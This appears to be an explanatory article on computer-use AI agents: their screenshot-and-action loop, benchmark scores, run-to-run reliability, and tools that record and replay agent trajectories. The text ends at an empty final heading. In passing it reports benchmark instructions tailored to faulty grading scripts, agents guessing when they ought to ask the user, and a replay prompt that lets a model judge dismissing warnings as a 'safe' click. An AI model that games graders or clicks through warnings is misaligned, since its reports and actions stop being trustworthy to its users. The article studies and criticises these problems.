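# Computer-use agents: replaying recorded actions and asking for human approval

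## How computer-use agents work and why the same task can turn out differently

Computer-use agents are AI systems that operate software through its graphical interface, reading the screen and issuing clicks and keystrokes as a person would. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all built one. An agent needs no special connection to a program, so it can fill in a form on an old reimbursement portal as readily as it edits a spreadsheet. But its mistakes affect real accounts and files. *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, a survey of the field by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), notes that a chatbot's mistake usually stays on the page as text, while the same mistake in live software can delete a file or make an unintended transfer.

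These agents are also inconsistent. An agent that completes a task once may fail at the same task later, even with the same model and instruction.

### The loop

Nearly all computer-use agents run the same loop, which OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use* describes. A program around the model, called the harness, sends the model a task and a screenshot. The model returns one or more actions from a short list: click, double-click, scroll, type, press a key, drag, move the pointer, wait, or take another screenshot. The harness carries them out, captures the changed screen and sends it back. The loop ends when the model returns no further action.

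A user might ask an agent to "Add Maria Lopez, 555-0142, to my contacts." The first screenshot shows a list of names with a plus sign in one corner. The model chooses to click the plus sign, but the click needs pixel coordinates, say 1180 across and 64 down. Researchers call the step of finding these coordinates grounding, and some agents use a separate, smaller model for it. The harness clicks there, and the next screenshot shows an empty form. The agent clicks the name field, types the name, clicks the phone field, types the number and clicks Save. The last screenshot shows Maria Lopez in the list, and the agent stops. The sequence of screens and actions is called the run's trajectory.

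Many agents receive the accessibility tree as well as a screenshot. The tree is a structured description of the interface that gives each element's role, name, value and place in the hierarchy, and it includes elements that aren't currently visible. The plus sign might appear in the tree as a button named "New contact". Another technique, set-of-marks, overlays a label on each clickable element of the screenshot, so that the model can pick a label instead of a position.

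*OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) found that generating the accessibility tree took between 3 and 26 seconds and could add thousands of tokens (the units of text a model processes) to every step. Using the tree didn't reliably reduce the number of steps. In a sample of one task per application, it cut a job in the image editor GIMP from 49 steps to 17, but a job in the word processor LibreOffice Writer went from 21 steps to the limit of 50.

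Even a correct decision can fail in execution. If the coordinates are slightly off, the agent may click the neighbouring button. A short delay can also cause a wrong click, as Chen and colleagues point out, because the screen may change between the screenshot and the action. OpenAI warns that clicks also land in the wrong place if a developer shrinks screenshots to save tokens but doesn't scale the model's coordinates back up. Batching can lengthen the delay between screenshot and action. OpenAI's current tool lets the model return several actions at once, and the harness runs them all before it takes the next screenshot. If one batch fills in both contact fields and presses Save, a warning about a duplicate entry that appears halfway through goes unseen until the batch ends.

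### How well the best agents do

Three benchmarks appear often in research on computer-use agents. OSWorld has 369 tasks on real desktop systems, in programs such as LibreOffice, Chrome and GIMP. AndroidWorld tests agents on mobile apps in a reproducible, emulated environment. WebArena is a realistic web environment for agents that navigate websites.

*Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes three parts of an OSWorld task: an instruction in plain language, a snapshot of a virtual machine with files and windows already in place, and a script that scores the machine's final state. The snapshot lets researchers run one task many times from the same starting point.

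The best agents now succeed most of the time on short tasks. XLANG Lab, a group at the University of Hong Kong, fixed more than 300 faults in the OSWorld benchmark and released the result as OSWorld-Verified. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the official results from August 2026, lists the top agent at 90.2% and Claude Fable 5, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, at 86.0%. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* reported a score of 69.7% on AndroidWorld in October 2025. By July 2026, *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) described AndroidWorld as saturated for specialised agents on simpler, single-app tasks.

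For *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), Mengqi Yuan and colleagues at XLANG Lab built 108 long workflows that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.7 made 318 tool calls on average, compared with about 30 in the original OSWorld. To submit an expense claim in one workflow, the agent reads a tutorial, extracts the amount from messy receipts, checks orders against email and bank records, reacts to a message that arrives midway, and asks the user about an inconsistency.

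Each workflow has about 27 checkpoints, and there are two ways to add them up. If task *i* of *N* earns a score *s<sub>i</sub>* between 0 and 1, then, in the notation of *RSIAgent* (2026), a paper that reports both:

$$\text{partial} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_i s_i \qquad\qquad \text{full} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[s_i = 1]$$

An agent that does everything except press Submit can earn most of the partial credit but no credit for full completion. Full completion matters most to the person who wanted the claim filed. Epoch AI, a research institute, charts full completion, while Steel.dev, a site that collects published results, ranks by partial credit. The table adds the late-November 2026 leaderboard from the *OSWorld 2.0* page of Snorkel AI, a data company that worked on the benchmark.

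| Model | Source of the result | Full completion | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Yuan and colleagues, June 2026 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum effort | Snorkel AI | 44.33% | 77.67% |
| Claude Opus 5, same listed setting | Snorkel AI | 31.43% | 68.31% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Snorkel AI | 39.25% | 69.56% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, via Steel.dev | 41.7% | 77.9% |
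| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, via Steel.dev | not given | 72.6% |

These rows can't be used to rank the models, because Anthropic modified the tasks and grading for its Fable 5.1 run and OpenAI used only the tasks that work offline. Snorkel AI also lists Opus 5 twice at the same setting, with scores 13 points apart, and doesn't explain why. The June and August releases of the benchmark differ in tasks and grading, which may explain the gap. The best agents seem to finish between a third and just under half of these workflows. That is a large improvement since June, but they are still too unreliable to spend money unsupervised.

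### Most of the time goes on deciding

Abhyankar and colleagues timed Agent S2, running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, on 37 OSWorld tasks. At every step the agent plans its next action, carries it out, then reflects on whether it worked. Planning and reflection took 75% to 94% of the total time, depending on the application. Taking the screenshot and performing the action together took about 2% to 5%. Steps late in a task could take three times as long as early ones, because each call to the model includes the history of all previous steps.

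Researchers worked out an efficient human route through each of 369 tasks by hand and compared 16 agents against it. Even the leading agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary. Double-spacing two paragraphs, which should take a person under 30 seconds, took an agent 12 minutes. That was with 2025 models, and the time has presumably come down since. How the time is divided is more interesting than the total, because agents spend nearly all of it working out a route they may already have found the day before.

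### The same task, ten times

An agent that decides its actions afresh on each run can act differently each time. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* by running OSWorld tasks repeatedly. With GPT-5 as its model, Agent S3, a newer agent framework, solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten. So on roughly 42% of tasks, the agent succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

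Most of their experiments use three runs per task. Their measure of reliability is the chance that *k* runs of a task all succeed. For a task with *c* successes in *n* runs it is

$$\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over tasks. A task that succeeds in two runs out of three adds two-thirds to the ordinary success rate and nothing to the three-run rate.

| Share of tasks solved | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
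|---|---|---|---|
| Single run, original instruction | 57.6% | 70.2% | 50.8% |
| All three runs, original instruction | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| All three, with cosmetic desktop changes | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| All three, clarified instruction | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| All three, clarified, plus a plan from earlier runs | 61.8% | 63.2% | 43.5% |
| All three, clarified, plan refined once more | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |

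If an agent using GPT-5 had the same 57.6% chance of success on every task, it would complete only 19% of tasks three times in a row. It actually did so on 45.4%, which means the failures are concentrated in certain tasks. The agent nearly always completes some tasks, almost never completes others, and gets different results from run to run on the rest.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues identify three sources of the flipping. The most obvious is randomness during execution. Language models normally pick each word by a weighted random draw, so identical inputs can give different outputs. When the team turned off the draw for three smaller models, the three-run rate rose for OpenCUA (12.5% to 18.0%) and UI-TARS (15.2% to 20.5%) but fell for Qwen (22.2% to 16.6%), so randomness cannot be the only cause. The environment is a second source. Changing only the wallpaper, cursor size, dock position,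 icon theme and time zone lowered Claude's score by more than five points. GPT-5's smaller drop was not statistically significant, and Kimi's score barely changed.

Ambiguous instructions also make results vary. When told to "make Times New Roman the default font", the GPT-5 agent changed the default for the open document, while the checking script wanted the default for all future documents. Both readings are reasonable. When the team rewrote the instructions to state what the script checks, GPT-5's three-run rate rose by 12 points. Some of that gain came from matching the instructions to faults in the script, which wouldn't help a real user. In one task, the user asks for five addresses but the script accepts exactly three, so the rewritten instruction asks for three. Adding a simulated user who explained what had gone wrong after each failed attempt, with up to five retries, raised the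 three-run rate further, to between 63% and 71% for all three models. However, the simulated user could see the evaluation results, which a real user can't.

The remaining source of variation is the plan. The contact task has several workable routes, some more reliable than others: the plus sign, a menu, a keyboard shortcut, or a search for an existing Maria Lopez first. Giving the agent a fixed plan that a model had written before any attempt did little to improve reliability. Plans drawn from earlier runs, with the successes and failures labelled, helped GPT-5 and Kimi. They hurt Claude at first, and another round of refinement only brought it back to about where it began. The authors suspect that Claude's habit of solving tasks with code made changes that their summaries of its runs missed. These plans are written advice that the model still interprets step by step, so the experiment is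 only indirect evidence about repeating the actions themselves.

### How small errors add up

If each step of a task succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and no error gets repaired, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% per step, a 30-step task succeeds 0.99³⁰ ≈ 74% of the time, and an average OSWorld 2.0 workflow, with 318 tool calls, succeeds about 4% of the time. To finish nine in ten such workflows, an agent could make at most about one error per 3,000 steps.

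Real agents depart from both assumptions. Their errors are not independent. An agent that misreads "default font" at the start will take a dozen correct steps towards the wrong result, and one that copes with a program's menus once will probably cope with them again. Failures therefore clump together. The OSWorld 2.0 scores fit this. If each of a task's roughly 27 checkpoints passed independently at the 77.67% rate in Opus 5's best row, about one task in a thousand would be completed, but the same row shows 44.33% completed. Clumping raises the average completion rate but makes retrying less useful, since a misreading that caused one failure can easily cause the next.

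Agents repair some of their mistakes, which is the purpose of the reflection step. If an agent caught and undid half of its errors, its 30-step success rate would rise from 74% to 86%. A click on the wrong field usually wastes only time, but noticing an error after sending a message or confirming a payment doesn't undo it. Yuan and colleagues found that agents spent under 7% of their budget on detecting and repairing their own errors. They lost track of stated constraints, skipped verification, and guessed when they should have asked the user.

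One remedy is to record a run that worked and replay it, so the model doesn't have to work out every step again. The other is to have the agent stop at an approval gate and ask a person before it takes an action that matters.

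## What a recording contains: from click macros to checked programs

A recording stores a trajectory in a form that software can replay. A list of clicks works if the screen looks exactly as it did the first time. The screen often changes, so most recordings also include descriptions of the buttons, tests of the screen, and slots, which are values that may change from run to run, such as a name or an amount.

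### Macros and office robots

The simplest recording is a coordinate macro, a list of mouse positions and keystrokes. To add Maria Lopez as a contact, the macro clicks the plus sign at (1180, 64), clicks the name field's position, types "Maria Lopez", and continues through the remaining steps until it clicks Save. If the user drags the contacts window 200 pixels to the right and 100 down, the plus sign moves to (1380, 164), but the macro still clicks at (1180, 64), which may be the desktop or another program's close button. The macro contains no description of the plus sign, so nothing stops it from typing Maria's name into whatever window is in front.

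Rescaling the coordinates helps a little. If the screen changes from 1920×1080 to 1600×900, multiplying by five-sixths moves the click to (983, 53). This works only if everything on the screen shrinks in proportion, and it doesn't correct for a dragged window. Zhao, Shanmugham and colleagues (2026) warn in *EchoPath* that old and rescaled coordinates can both miss after a resize, a drag or a change of layout.

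Businesses use a relative of the macro called robotic process automation, or RPA. An RPA bot records a worker's data entry and form filling, then repeats it, as Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) describe in *Get Experience from Practice*. Browser tools such as Chrome Recorder and Playwright do the same for web pages. Their scripts can identify a button by its selector, an address within the page's structure such as "the element whose ID is submit". Such a selector still works when the window moves, but it fails if a redesign changes the ID, even if the page looks the same. Some pages generate their elements anew on each load, which Feng and colleagues name as a common reason why recorded sequences fail.

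Old desktop software is harder to record, according to edunteman in *Show HN*, the May 2025 Hacker News post that launched the recording tool Muscle-Mem. His company, Pig, built agents for ageing Windows applications in healthcare, lending and manufacturing. The applications' accessibility data was slow to read and often missing, and people who wrote their own scripts tended to prefer a function that searches the screen for a picture of the button. Most of these businesses already had RPA scripts that usually worked, but they became interested in agents because agents could handle the occasional odd cases that broke the scripts.

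### Saving an agent's own run

A person has to demonstrate a macro or write a script, but an agent's successful run can serve as the demonstration because the harness already has every action the model generated.

Muscle-Mem stores the agent's tool calls, the commands through which a model requests a click or a keystroke, and repeats them in order. With a step, a developer can store a snapshot of any feature of the environment they choose, along with a function that decides whether the live environment still matches. The sample code used a numerical summary of the screenshot, and a commenter objected that the clock in the corner of the screen would change it. edunteman replied that he didn't yet know how to mark the parts of a screen that should change. He also hadn't solved slots, the values in a step that vary between runs. If an agent looks up a customer and then clicks that customer's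 row, the right row depends on the lookup, so repeating the original click may select the wrong customer.

Muscle-Mem's launch post describes checks before and after each step. Whoever installs the tool supplies these checks, so a recording can contain a thorough test of the screen or almost none. *PreAct* (Li, 2026), a paper on a rival system, calls Muscle-Mem's replay blind, which is hard to reconcile with the launch post.

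Stagehand, a browser-automation tool from the company Browserbase, can save a single action or a whole run. Browserbase's *Stagehand Caching* (2026) announced the single-action version in February. When an instruction such as "click the Sign in button" succeeds, the company's servers keep the selector the model found and a fingerprint of the page (a short code computed from its contents). If the same request arrives for a matching page within 48 hours, Stagehand uses the stored selector without calling the model. Browserbase's *We built caching into Stagehand. Here's how it works* says the matching is strict because a wrong click is worse than a slow one.

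A saved run has no such fingerprint in its key. According to Browserbase's *Deterministic Agent Scripts*, Stagehand reuses a run only if the instruction, the starting web address, and the agent's options and configuration all match. Changing a single word of the instruction or switching to another model triggers a fresh run with the model in charge. Source code quoted in Stagehand's documentation shows that replay can repeat steps such as going to an address, acting on an element, filling in a form, scrolling, waiting, and pressing keys.

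The same code skips steps where the agent extracted information from a page, and in Stagehand's format the file also stores the original run's final result. Replaying a saved run that looked up a price would apparently return the original price every time. This kind of recording suits tasks that change something, such as submitting a form, better than tasks that read something.

Stagehand does have slots, so a developer can write "type %email% into the email input" and supply the address separately. The stored key contains the slot's name but not its value, so in Browserbase's example, Alice's address and Bob's share one recording. If the developer writes the address into the instruction itself, every new person needs a new recording. Writing private data into the instruction can also expose it, because the file keeps the instruction as readable text. One of Browserbase's examples puts a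 password in the instruction, and Browserbase suggests committing these files to version control, where colleagues could read the password.

### A program for adding a contact

Li's PreAct stores a run as a state machine. Each state has a step check, which tests the live screen, and each transition has an action. After the agent first completes a task, a language model converts the recorded run into this form. Li prints one of these state machines in full, made from a run in which the agent added a contact called Emilia Gonzalez on an Android phone.

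| State | What the step check looks for | Action that leads to the next state |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts app open | The button for creating a contact | Click that button |
| New-contact form open | A text field marked "First name" | Type the first name |
| First name entered | A text field marked "Last name" | Type the last name |
| Last name entered | A text field marked "Phone" | Type the phone number |
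| Phone number entered | The word "Mobile" in the phone-type selector | Click "Mobile" |
| Phone type selected | A "Save" button in the toolbar | Click "Save" |
| Contact saved | No particular element | None |

The program has one more transition, which opens the Contacts app when it is already open. The converting model added it unnecessarily, but it does no harm. Each check allows two to five seconds for the screen to update. The actions identify their targets by entries in the accessibility tree, so they still work if the buttons move.

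The program has three slots, for first name, last name and phone number. To add Maria Lopez, PreAct replaces Emilia's details with "Maria", "Lopez" and "555-0142" and runs the same program. Everything else stays as it was on the first run. The program always chooses "Mobile", even for an office number, because the agent clicked that option and only typed values became slots. It also has nowhere to put an email address.

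The step checks are weaker than the names of the states suggest. "First name entered" requires only that the "Last name" field be visible, and an ordinary contact form shows that field before anything is typed. Li's introduction describes a check that the name field contains the typed value, but the printed program has no such check. The final state has no check at all, not even for whether Maria is in the list of contacts. A program like this could reach its last step without creating a contact, and Li reports one that did. To catch such cases, PreAct relies on a separate store-time check, which tests that a new recording completes its task before keeping it.

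In Li's notation, a program is

$$P = (S, T, M, V)$$

*S* is the set of states and *T* the set of transitions, where (*s<sub>i</sub>*, *s<sub>j</sub>*, *a*) means that action *a* leads from state *s<sub>i</sub>* to state *s<sub>j</sub>*. *M* holds the task description, the application, the list of slots and a signature for the family of tasks the program serves. *V* holds patterns for reading an answer off the screen, which question-answering tasks need but the contact program doesn't.

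A graph can handle variations that a list of steps can't. For example, some versions of an app ask for confirmation before deleting something and others don't, so a state can have two exits, and replay takes one or the other depending on what is on the screen. If a new dialog appears later, PreAct can add a state for it without rewriting the program. The contact program runs in a straight line and uses none of this flexibility. Li contrasts PreAct with an earlier system, ActionEngine, which also builds a state machine but converts it into an ordinary Python script before running it. The script no longer has separate states, so it lacks the natural places to check the screen.

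The program's quality depends on the model that writes it. In Li's audit, about 28% of the Android programs left out a step for navigating back.

### Pictures, preconditions and permitted changes

PreAct needs the accessibility tree to find its targets, and some things never appear there, such as the drawing canvas in one of Li's test tasks. EchoPath, which Zhao and colleagues built at Johns Hopkins University and Amazon, stores pictures instead. For each click it keeps a small image cropped around the target, the original screenshot and coordinates, the screen size and details of the window. Before clicking, it searches the current screen for the cropped image, so it can find the plus sign even if the contacts window has moved.

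The pictures are one part of a larger record, which Zhao and colleagues write as

$$m = (K, u, \Pi, A, \mathcal{E}, B, v, r, \ell)$$

*K* is a set of keys for finding the recording when a similar task comes up, and *u* names the application. Π holds the preconditions, such as which program must be active, and the expected effects. *A* is the sequence of actions, 𝓔 is the evidence for each action, including the cropped images, and *B* lists the slots. *v* is the evidence that the original run produced the right result, *r* is a report on how EchoPath turned the run into a recording, and ℓ is the recording's current status. EchoPath normally replays only recordings whose status is active, and it can retire or quarantine the others.

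EchoPath is stricter about slots than the systems above. It classifies every action as fixed or flexible. Clicks, keyboard shortcuts, waits and saving are fixed, while typing or pasting text can be flexible. A recording for updating client records might accept a new name in the search box and a new phone number in the form, but the clicks between them could not change. If a new task would require a different fixed action, EchoPath does not replay the recording and hands the task back to the model.

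Picture matching and the accessibility tree have different weaknesses. A new icon theme could presumably break a picture match without changing the names in the tree. A table with an identical "Edit" button in every row is also a problem for picture matching, because one cropped image matches them all. EchoPath is designed to reject ambiguous matches, so it should stop rather than edit the wrong row.

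### Precise or general

A very exact recording fails when the application changes slightly, while a very general one leaves the details to a model, which may get them wrong. AgentRR, the framework that Feng and colleagues propose, deals with this by keeping recordings of the same task, which they call experiences, at several levels of generality.

A low-level experience is a sequence of specific operations, usually a script with variables. It runs quickly but works only if the application's layout stays the same. A high-level experience describes the task without tying it to a platform or layout, and a model has to turn it into actions each time. For the contact task, the low-level version might be "click the element with this ID, then type the first name into that field", while the high-level version might be "start a new contact, enter the name and number, and save". Only the high-level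 version would be much use after a move from an Android phone to a Windows desktop. AgentRR uses the low-level version when the platform and application match the original, and the high-level one otherwise.

Both levels come with check functions, which test whether an action is allowed. A check might block a payment the user hasn't confirmed, or make sure the fields an entry depends on are complete. A user can write these functions as code, or a model can generate them from a description. Feng and colleagues want them to be much smaller than the agent's model, so a person can audit them.

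The only worked example is a web form that a user fills in twice while a browser recorder runs, once in field order and once out of order. The system replays both traces to see whether they still work, and a language model then produces the two levels of experience. During a later run, the agent tries to fill in the date after the gate. The web page would accept this, but the check function rejects it because neither trace showed that order. The check makes replay safer but also blocks some harmless actions, which the user can allow only by recording more demonstrations.

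The paper rates AgentRR "high" for speed, accuracy and generality, but it gives no success rate or running time for AgentRR on this form and reports no other experiments. The ratings are therefore best read as design goals.

AgentRR also separates the question of who makes a recording from the question of who runs it. Feng and colleagues suggest eight combinations:

| Who records | Who replays | Purpose |
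|---|---|---|
| Person | Model | Automating a task by demonstration |
| Model | Person | Teaching, or understanding what an agent did |
| Model | The same model | Doing a task the same way each time |
| Model | Another model | Passing on knowledge |
| Large model | Small model | Faster runs on cheaper hardware |
| Small model | Large model | Checking and refining a recording |
| Untrusted model | Trusted model | Protecting private data |
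| Trusted model | Untrusted model | Exploring new solutions safely |

Pairing an untrusted recorder with a trusted replayer is most directly relevant to safety. A powerful model in the cloud works out how to do the task in a sandbox, where it can't affect real accounts. A small agent in a trusted environment then repeats the recorded procedure on the real system. The user's data needn't reach the cloud model, and only vetted actions take place. Someone still has to vet the recordings. That also applies to the public library Feng and colleagues imagine, where users would download recordings made by strangers.

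### OpenAI's Record & Replay

In June 2026 OpenAI released Record & Replay for Codex, its agent app. The feature runs only on Macs, and OpenAI initially did not offer it in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom or Switzerland. It works quite differently from a macro recorder, although its name suggests one.

The user starts a recording and carries out a task, such as filing an expense, while Codex captures the actions and the contents of the windows. When the user stops, Codex drafts what OpenAI calls a skill. According to the feature's documentation, OpenAI's *Record & Replay*, the skill covers when to use the workflow, what inputs it needs, which steps to follow and how to verify the result. The inputs serve as slots that the user can fill with a different file or date range next time. OpenAI's *Introducing Record & Replay* describes the skill as "inspectable, editable". In the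 documentation, OpenAI encourages users to add preferences that a demonstration can't reveal, such as a naming convention, and advises them to keep secrets out of the recording.

The model still interprets the skill on every run. The user asks for the skill in a new conversation, and the documentation says that "Codex uses the skill as reusable context for the task." Codex then completes the work with whatever tools are available, which may be computer use, browser actions, installed plugins or a mixture. The documentation describes no way to run the recorded clicks on their own. An OpenAI skill is therefore much closer to AgentRR's high-level experience than to a macro or a PreAct program.

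This makes the feature adaptable but less predictable. If the expense site moves its Submit button, a model that reads "submit the claim" can look for the button in its new place. But two runs of the same skill may take different routes, one through the website and the next through a plugin, and either may contain a mistake that wasn't in the demonstration. A person who reads the skill beforehand learns the intended steps but can't tell exactly which buttons the agent will press.

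A well-written skill should still reduce the variation caused by vague instructions, as clearer wording did for Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues. They also gave the agent plans drawn from earlier runs, which had mixed effects. These plans resemble OpenAI's skills more closely than the clearer wording does, but they came from the agent's own attempts rather than a person's demonstration. OpenAI's documentation gives no success rates, so it is unknown how consistently Codex follows a skill.

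The table compares the formats when replay goes to plan. Several of them call on a model when something goes wrong.

| Recording | What it stores | Does a model decide each step? | What may vary from run to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate macro | Positions and keystrokes | No | Nothing |
| Selector-based browser script | Actions and selectors | No | Position of the elements |
| Muscle-Mem | Tool calls, plus snapshots that the developer chooses | No | Whatever the developer's comparison tolerates |
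| Stagehand, whole run | Steps, selectors, instruction, start address, configuration and result | No | Slot values |
| PreAct | States with step checks, actions and slots | No | Slot values, position of the elements, and the route if the program branches |
| EchoPath | Actions, cropped images, preconditions, slots and proof of the original result | No | Text in the declared slots, and position of the targets |
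| AgentRR, low-level | Script with variables, and check functions | No, though a model may supply the values | Values within the stated constraints |
| AgentRR, high-level | General description of the task, and check functions | Yes | Actions, layout and platform, within the checks |
| OpenAI skill | Written steps, inputs and a way to verify the result | Yes | Inputs, actions, route and tools |

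## How replay checks the screen and when it hands back control

Suppose a phone already holds PreAct's program for adding Emilia Gonzalez, and the user now asks to add Maria Lopez. To reuse the program, the software has to pick it out of the library, decide whether the phone is in a suitable state, enter Maria's details, find each button on the current screen, and notice when something goes wrong. Replay systems differ mainly in how much they check at each of these points and in what they do when a check fails.

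In outline, the loop that Li wrote for PreAct looks like this:

```
program = choose a stored program for the request
if there is one:
    fill its slots from the request
    for each state in the program:
        test the live screen against the state's step check
        if the check fails: stop replaying
        carry out the action that leads to the next state
        if the action fails: stop replaying
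    if replay reached the end and covered more than half the program:
        report success and finish
give the task to the agent, starting from the live screen
if the agent succeeds:
    turn its run into a new program, and test it before storing it
```

A language model chooses the program and fills the slots, but no model runs in the inner loop. Each step check confirms that the next action makes sense and gives some evidence that the last one worked. For example, if tapping the plus sign didn't open a form, there will be no "First name" field, and replay stops before it types anything.

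The loop reports success once the program reaches its final state, which has no check of its own. In an experiment, the benchmark's scoring script then looks for the contact, but an ordinary user has no such script.

### Choosing the recording

Li tested whether the model picks the right stored program, using 45 reworded requests, three for each of 15 Android programs. The model picked the original program or an equivalent one for 34 requests and picked none for the other 11. It never picked a program for a different kind of task. When the model picks none, the agent does the task from scratch, so the only loss is time.

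A cheaper method uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The software picks the program whose description is most similar to the request, provided the similarity is above a threshold. Both embedding models that Li tried found a suitable program for all 45 requests at a well-chosen threshold. But with the threshold at 0.50, one of the models picked a program for 14 of 15 unrelated requests. Between 0.65 and 0.85, it picked a program for none of them. These thresholds come from the same requests used to measure accuracy, so the perfect scores may not carry over to another library.

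Requests that resemble a stored task without matching it are harder. Li stored four programs built from a set of six desktop tasks, then gave the system 30 other tasks. The model wrongly picked a stored program for about six of them. For one task about email in Thunderbird, it chose a program for clearing Chrome's history. The step checks then failed on the unfamiliar screens, as they should, but the attempt left the agent with less time to do the task properly. The agent completed 16.7 of the 30 tasks on average, compared with about 20 in a single run without stored programs. One comparison run is too few to estimate the size of the loss.

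EchoPath matches requests by their wording. Zhao and colleagues give each recording a compatibility score, which has to reach 0.75:

$$S = 0.40\,s + 0.15\,(g_{\text{active}} + g_{\text{validated}}) + 0.10\,(g_{\text{app}} + g_{\text{viable}}) + 0.05\,(g_{\text{type}} + g_{\text{actions}})$$

Here *s* measures, from 0 to 1, how much the wording of the request overlaps with the recording's description. Each *g* is 1 if the recording passes a particular test, such as belonging to the right application, and 0 if it doesn't. A recording must pass every one of these tests to be eligible. For eligible recordings, the *g* terms therefore always add up to 0.60, and the rule depends only on whether the wording is similar enough (*s* ≥ 0.375).

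In Zhao and colleagues' test, EchoPath always found the right recording as the library grew from 159 to 659 recordings, and the average lookup time rose from about 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. But the test requests were light paraphrases of the stored descriptions, and the library always contained the right recording. The test doesn't show what EchoPath does when no recording fits, a situation that caused problems for PreAct.

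### Testing the starting screen and filling the slots

A suitable recording can still start on the wrong screen. EchoPath therefore runs a start test, which compares the opening screen with the recording's preconditions and cropped images. Zhao and colleagues tried the test on 50 recordings, using stored screenshots rather than live software.

| Screenshot used as the opening screen | Right response | Correct out of 50 |
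|---|---|---|
| From the original run, just before the first click | Accept | 49 |
| From the original run, after optional start-up steps | Accept | 46 |
| From a different application, where possible | Reject | 39 |

The start test rarely rejects a usable screen. Accepting an unsuitable one is the more worrying error, and the test did this for 11 of the 50 unsuitable screens. With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 35%. How much this matters depends on how often replay starts in the wrong place. If one start in ten were unsuitable, about one accepted replay in 40 would begin on the wrong screen.

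Zhao and colleagues trace the false alarms to faint or repeated matches, but they don't explain the misses. Some may occur because many applications share the same menu and close icons. The wrong application is probably easier to detect than the wrong customer's record in the right application, since two customers' pages may differ only in a name. Still, accepting a bad start doesn't automatically cause a wrong click, because each later click has to pass its own image match.

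EchoPath asks a model whether to run the recording as it is, replace values in its declared slots, or reject it. The software then enforces the choice. In 50 trials it applied every permitted replacement, and in another 50 it blocked every attempt to alter a fixed action. Zhao and colleagues wrote the model's answers for these trials themselves, so the trials show that EchoPath enforces its rules but don't test whether a model fills in the right values. The rules would allow a model to put Maria's old phone number in the phone slot, for example.

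### Finding the button again

EchoPath finds a button by matching its cropped image against the screen, a method that Zhao and colleagues call target re-aiming. The recording also holds the position of the click inside the image. EchoPath resizes the crop to 31 sizes, from half to double, and slides each version across the current screenshot. At every position it computes a score:

$$\gamma = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\langle Q-\bar{Q},\ C-\bar{C}\rangle}{\lVert Q-\bar{Q}\rVert\,\lVert C-\bar{C}\rVert}\right)$$

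*C* is the list of pixel brightnesses in the crop, *Q* is the same for the patch of screen beneath it, and the bars mark their averages. The score is 1 when light and dark fall in exactly the same pattern and near 0 when the two patterns are unrelated. (For an almost uniform crop, the denominator would be close to zero, so EchoPath compares the pixels directly.)

A high score is not enough, because the same icon may appear twice. EchoPath also finds the best match elsewhere on the screen and accepts the first only if

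$$\gamma_1 \ge 0.78 \quad\text{and}\quad \gamma_1 - \gamma_2 \ge 0.02$$

For example, the plus sign moved from (1180, 64) to (1380, 164) when the user dragged the contacts window. If the crop is 80 pixels wide and 40 high, with the click at its centre, the best match has its top-left corner at (1340, 144). EchoPath adds half the width and half the height and clicks at (1380, 164). If either condition fails, it doesn't click.

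Zhao and colleagues tested this on 200 recorded clicks. As a basic check, they first searched for each crop in the screenshot it came from. EchoPath accepted 191 and placed every one exactly. They then resized each screenshot by a random factor between 0.6 and 1.6. EchoPath accepted 190, of which 188 landed within two pixels of the right point and the other two within ten. Most of the rejections involved repeated or nearly identical targets. The method copes with a change of size, but the tests included no redesigned icons, new themes or rearranged toolbars. Zhao and colleagues list such changes among its weaknesses.

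The formula also ignores uniform changes in brightness and contrast, and EchoPath works in greyscale by default, so a greyed-out Save button could score almost as well as a working one. The second condition does not always prevent EchoPath from choosing the wrong row of a table. It stops EchoPath when several identical "Edit" buttons are on the screen, but if the user has scrolled so that only one is visible, that button easily meets the condition, even if it belongs to the wrong customer.

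### Repairing one step or planning afresh

A failed match may mean only that a tooltip is covering the plus sign, or it may mean that the whole procedure no longer applies. Zhao and colleagues treat these cases differently.

If the step still makes sense but EchoPath can't find its target, it gives a model the live screenshot, the recorded action and the old crop, and asks it to find the target. The model can instead return a single click that clears an obstruction, such as closing a tooltip, but the prompt forbids it from taking the task any further. Replay then continues, so the repair can take as little as one model call.

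EchoPath stops direct replay when the wrong application is active, a required document is missing, a fixed action would have to change, or the result of a step conflicts with the recording. A model then plans the remaining steps from the live screen, sometimes using the old recording as a guide. For example, the model would have to take over if the task were to add a contact with an email address and the recording had no step for the email field, because repairing existing steps cannot add a missing one.

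It isn't always clear from a screenshot whether a dialog is a temporary blocker or a reason to hand back control. A warning that a record for Maria Lopez already exists also covers the form, and a model that mistakes it for a temporary blocker might press "Continue". EchoPath's prompt allows one "safe" click on a control that dismisses, continues, cancels or closes, and the model has to judge what is safe. The prompt's examples of temporary blockers include a keyring prompt, which asks the user to unlock stored passwords.

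After any failure, PreAct has the full agent take over from the live screen and finish the task. This is simpler, and the software doesn't have to diagnose the problem, but a small obstruction early in a long recording means paying for model calls for the rest of the task. The agent also starts with a half-finished task. If the phone saved Maria's contact just before a check failed, an agent that starts again from the contact list could add her twice.

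### Reuse, rewrite or reject

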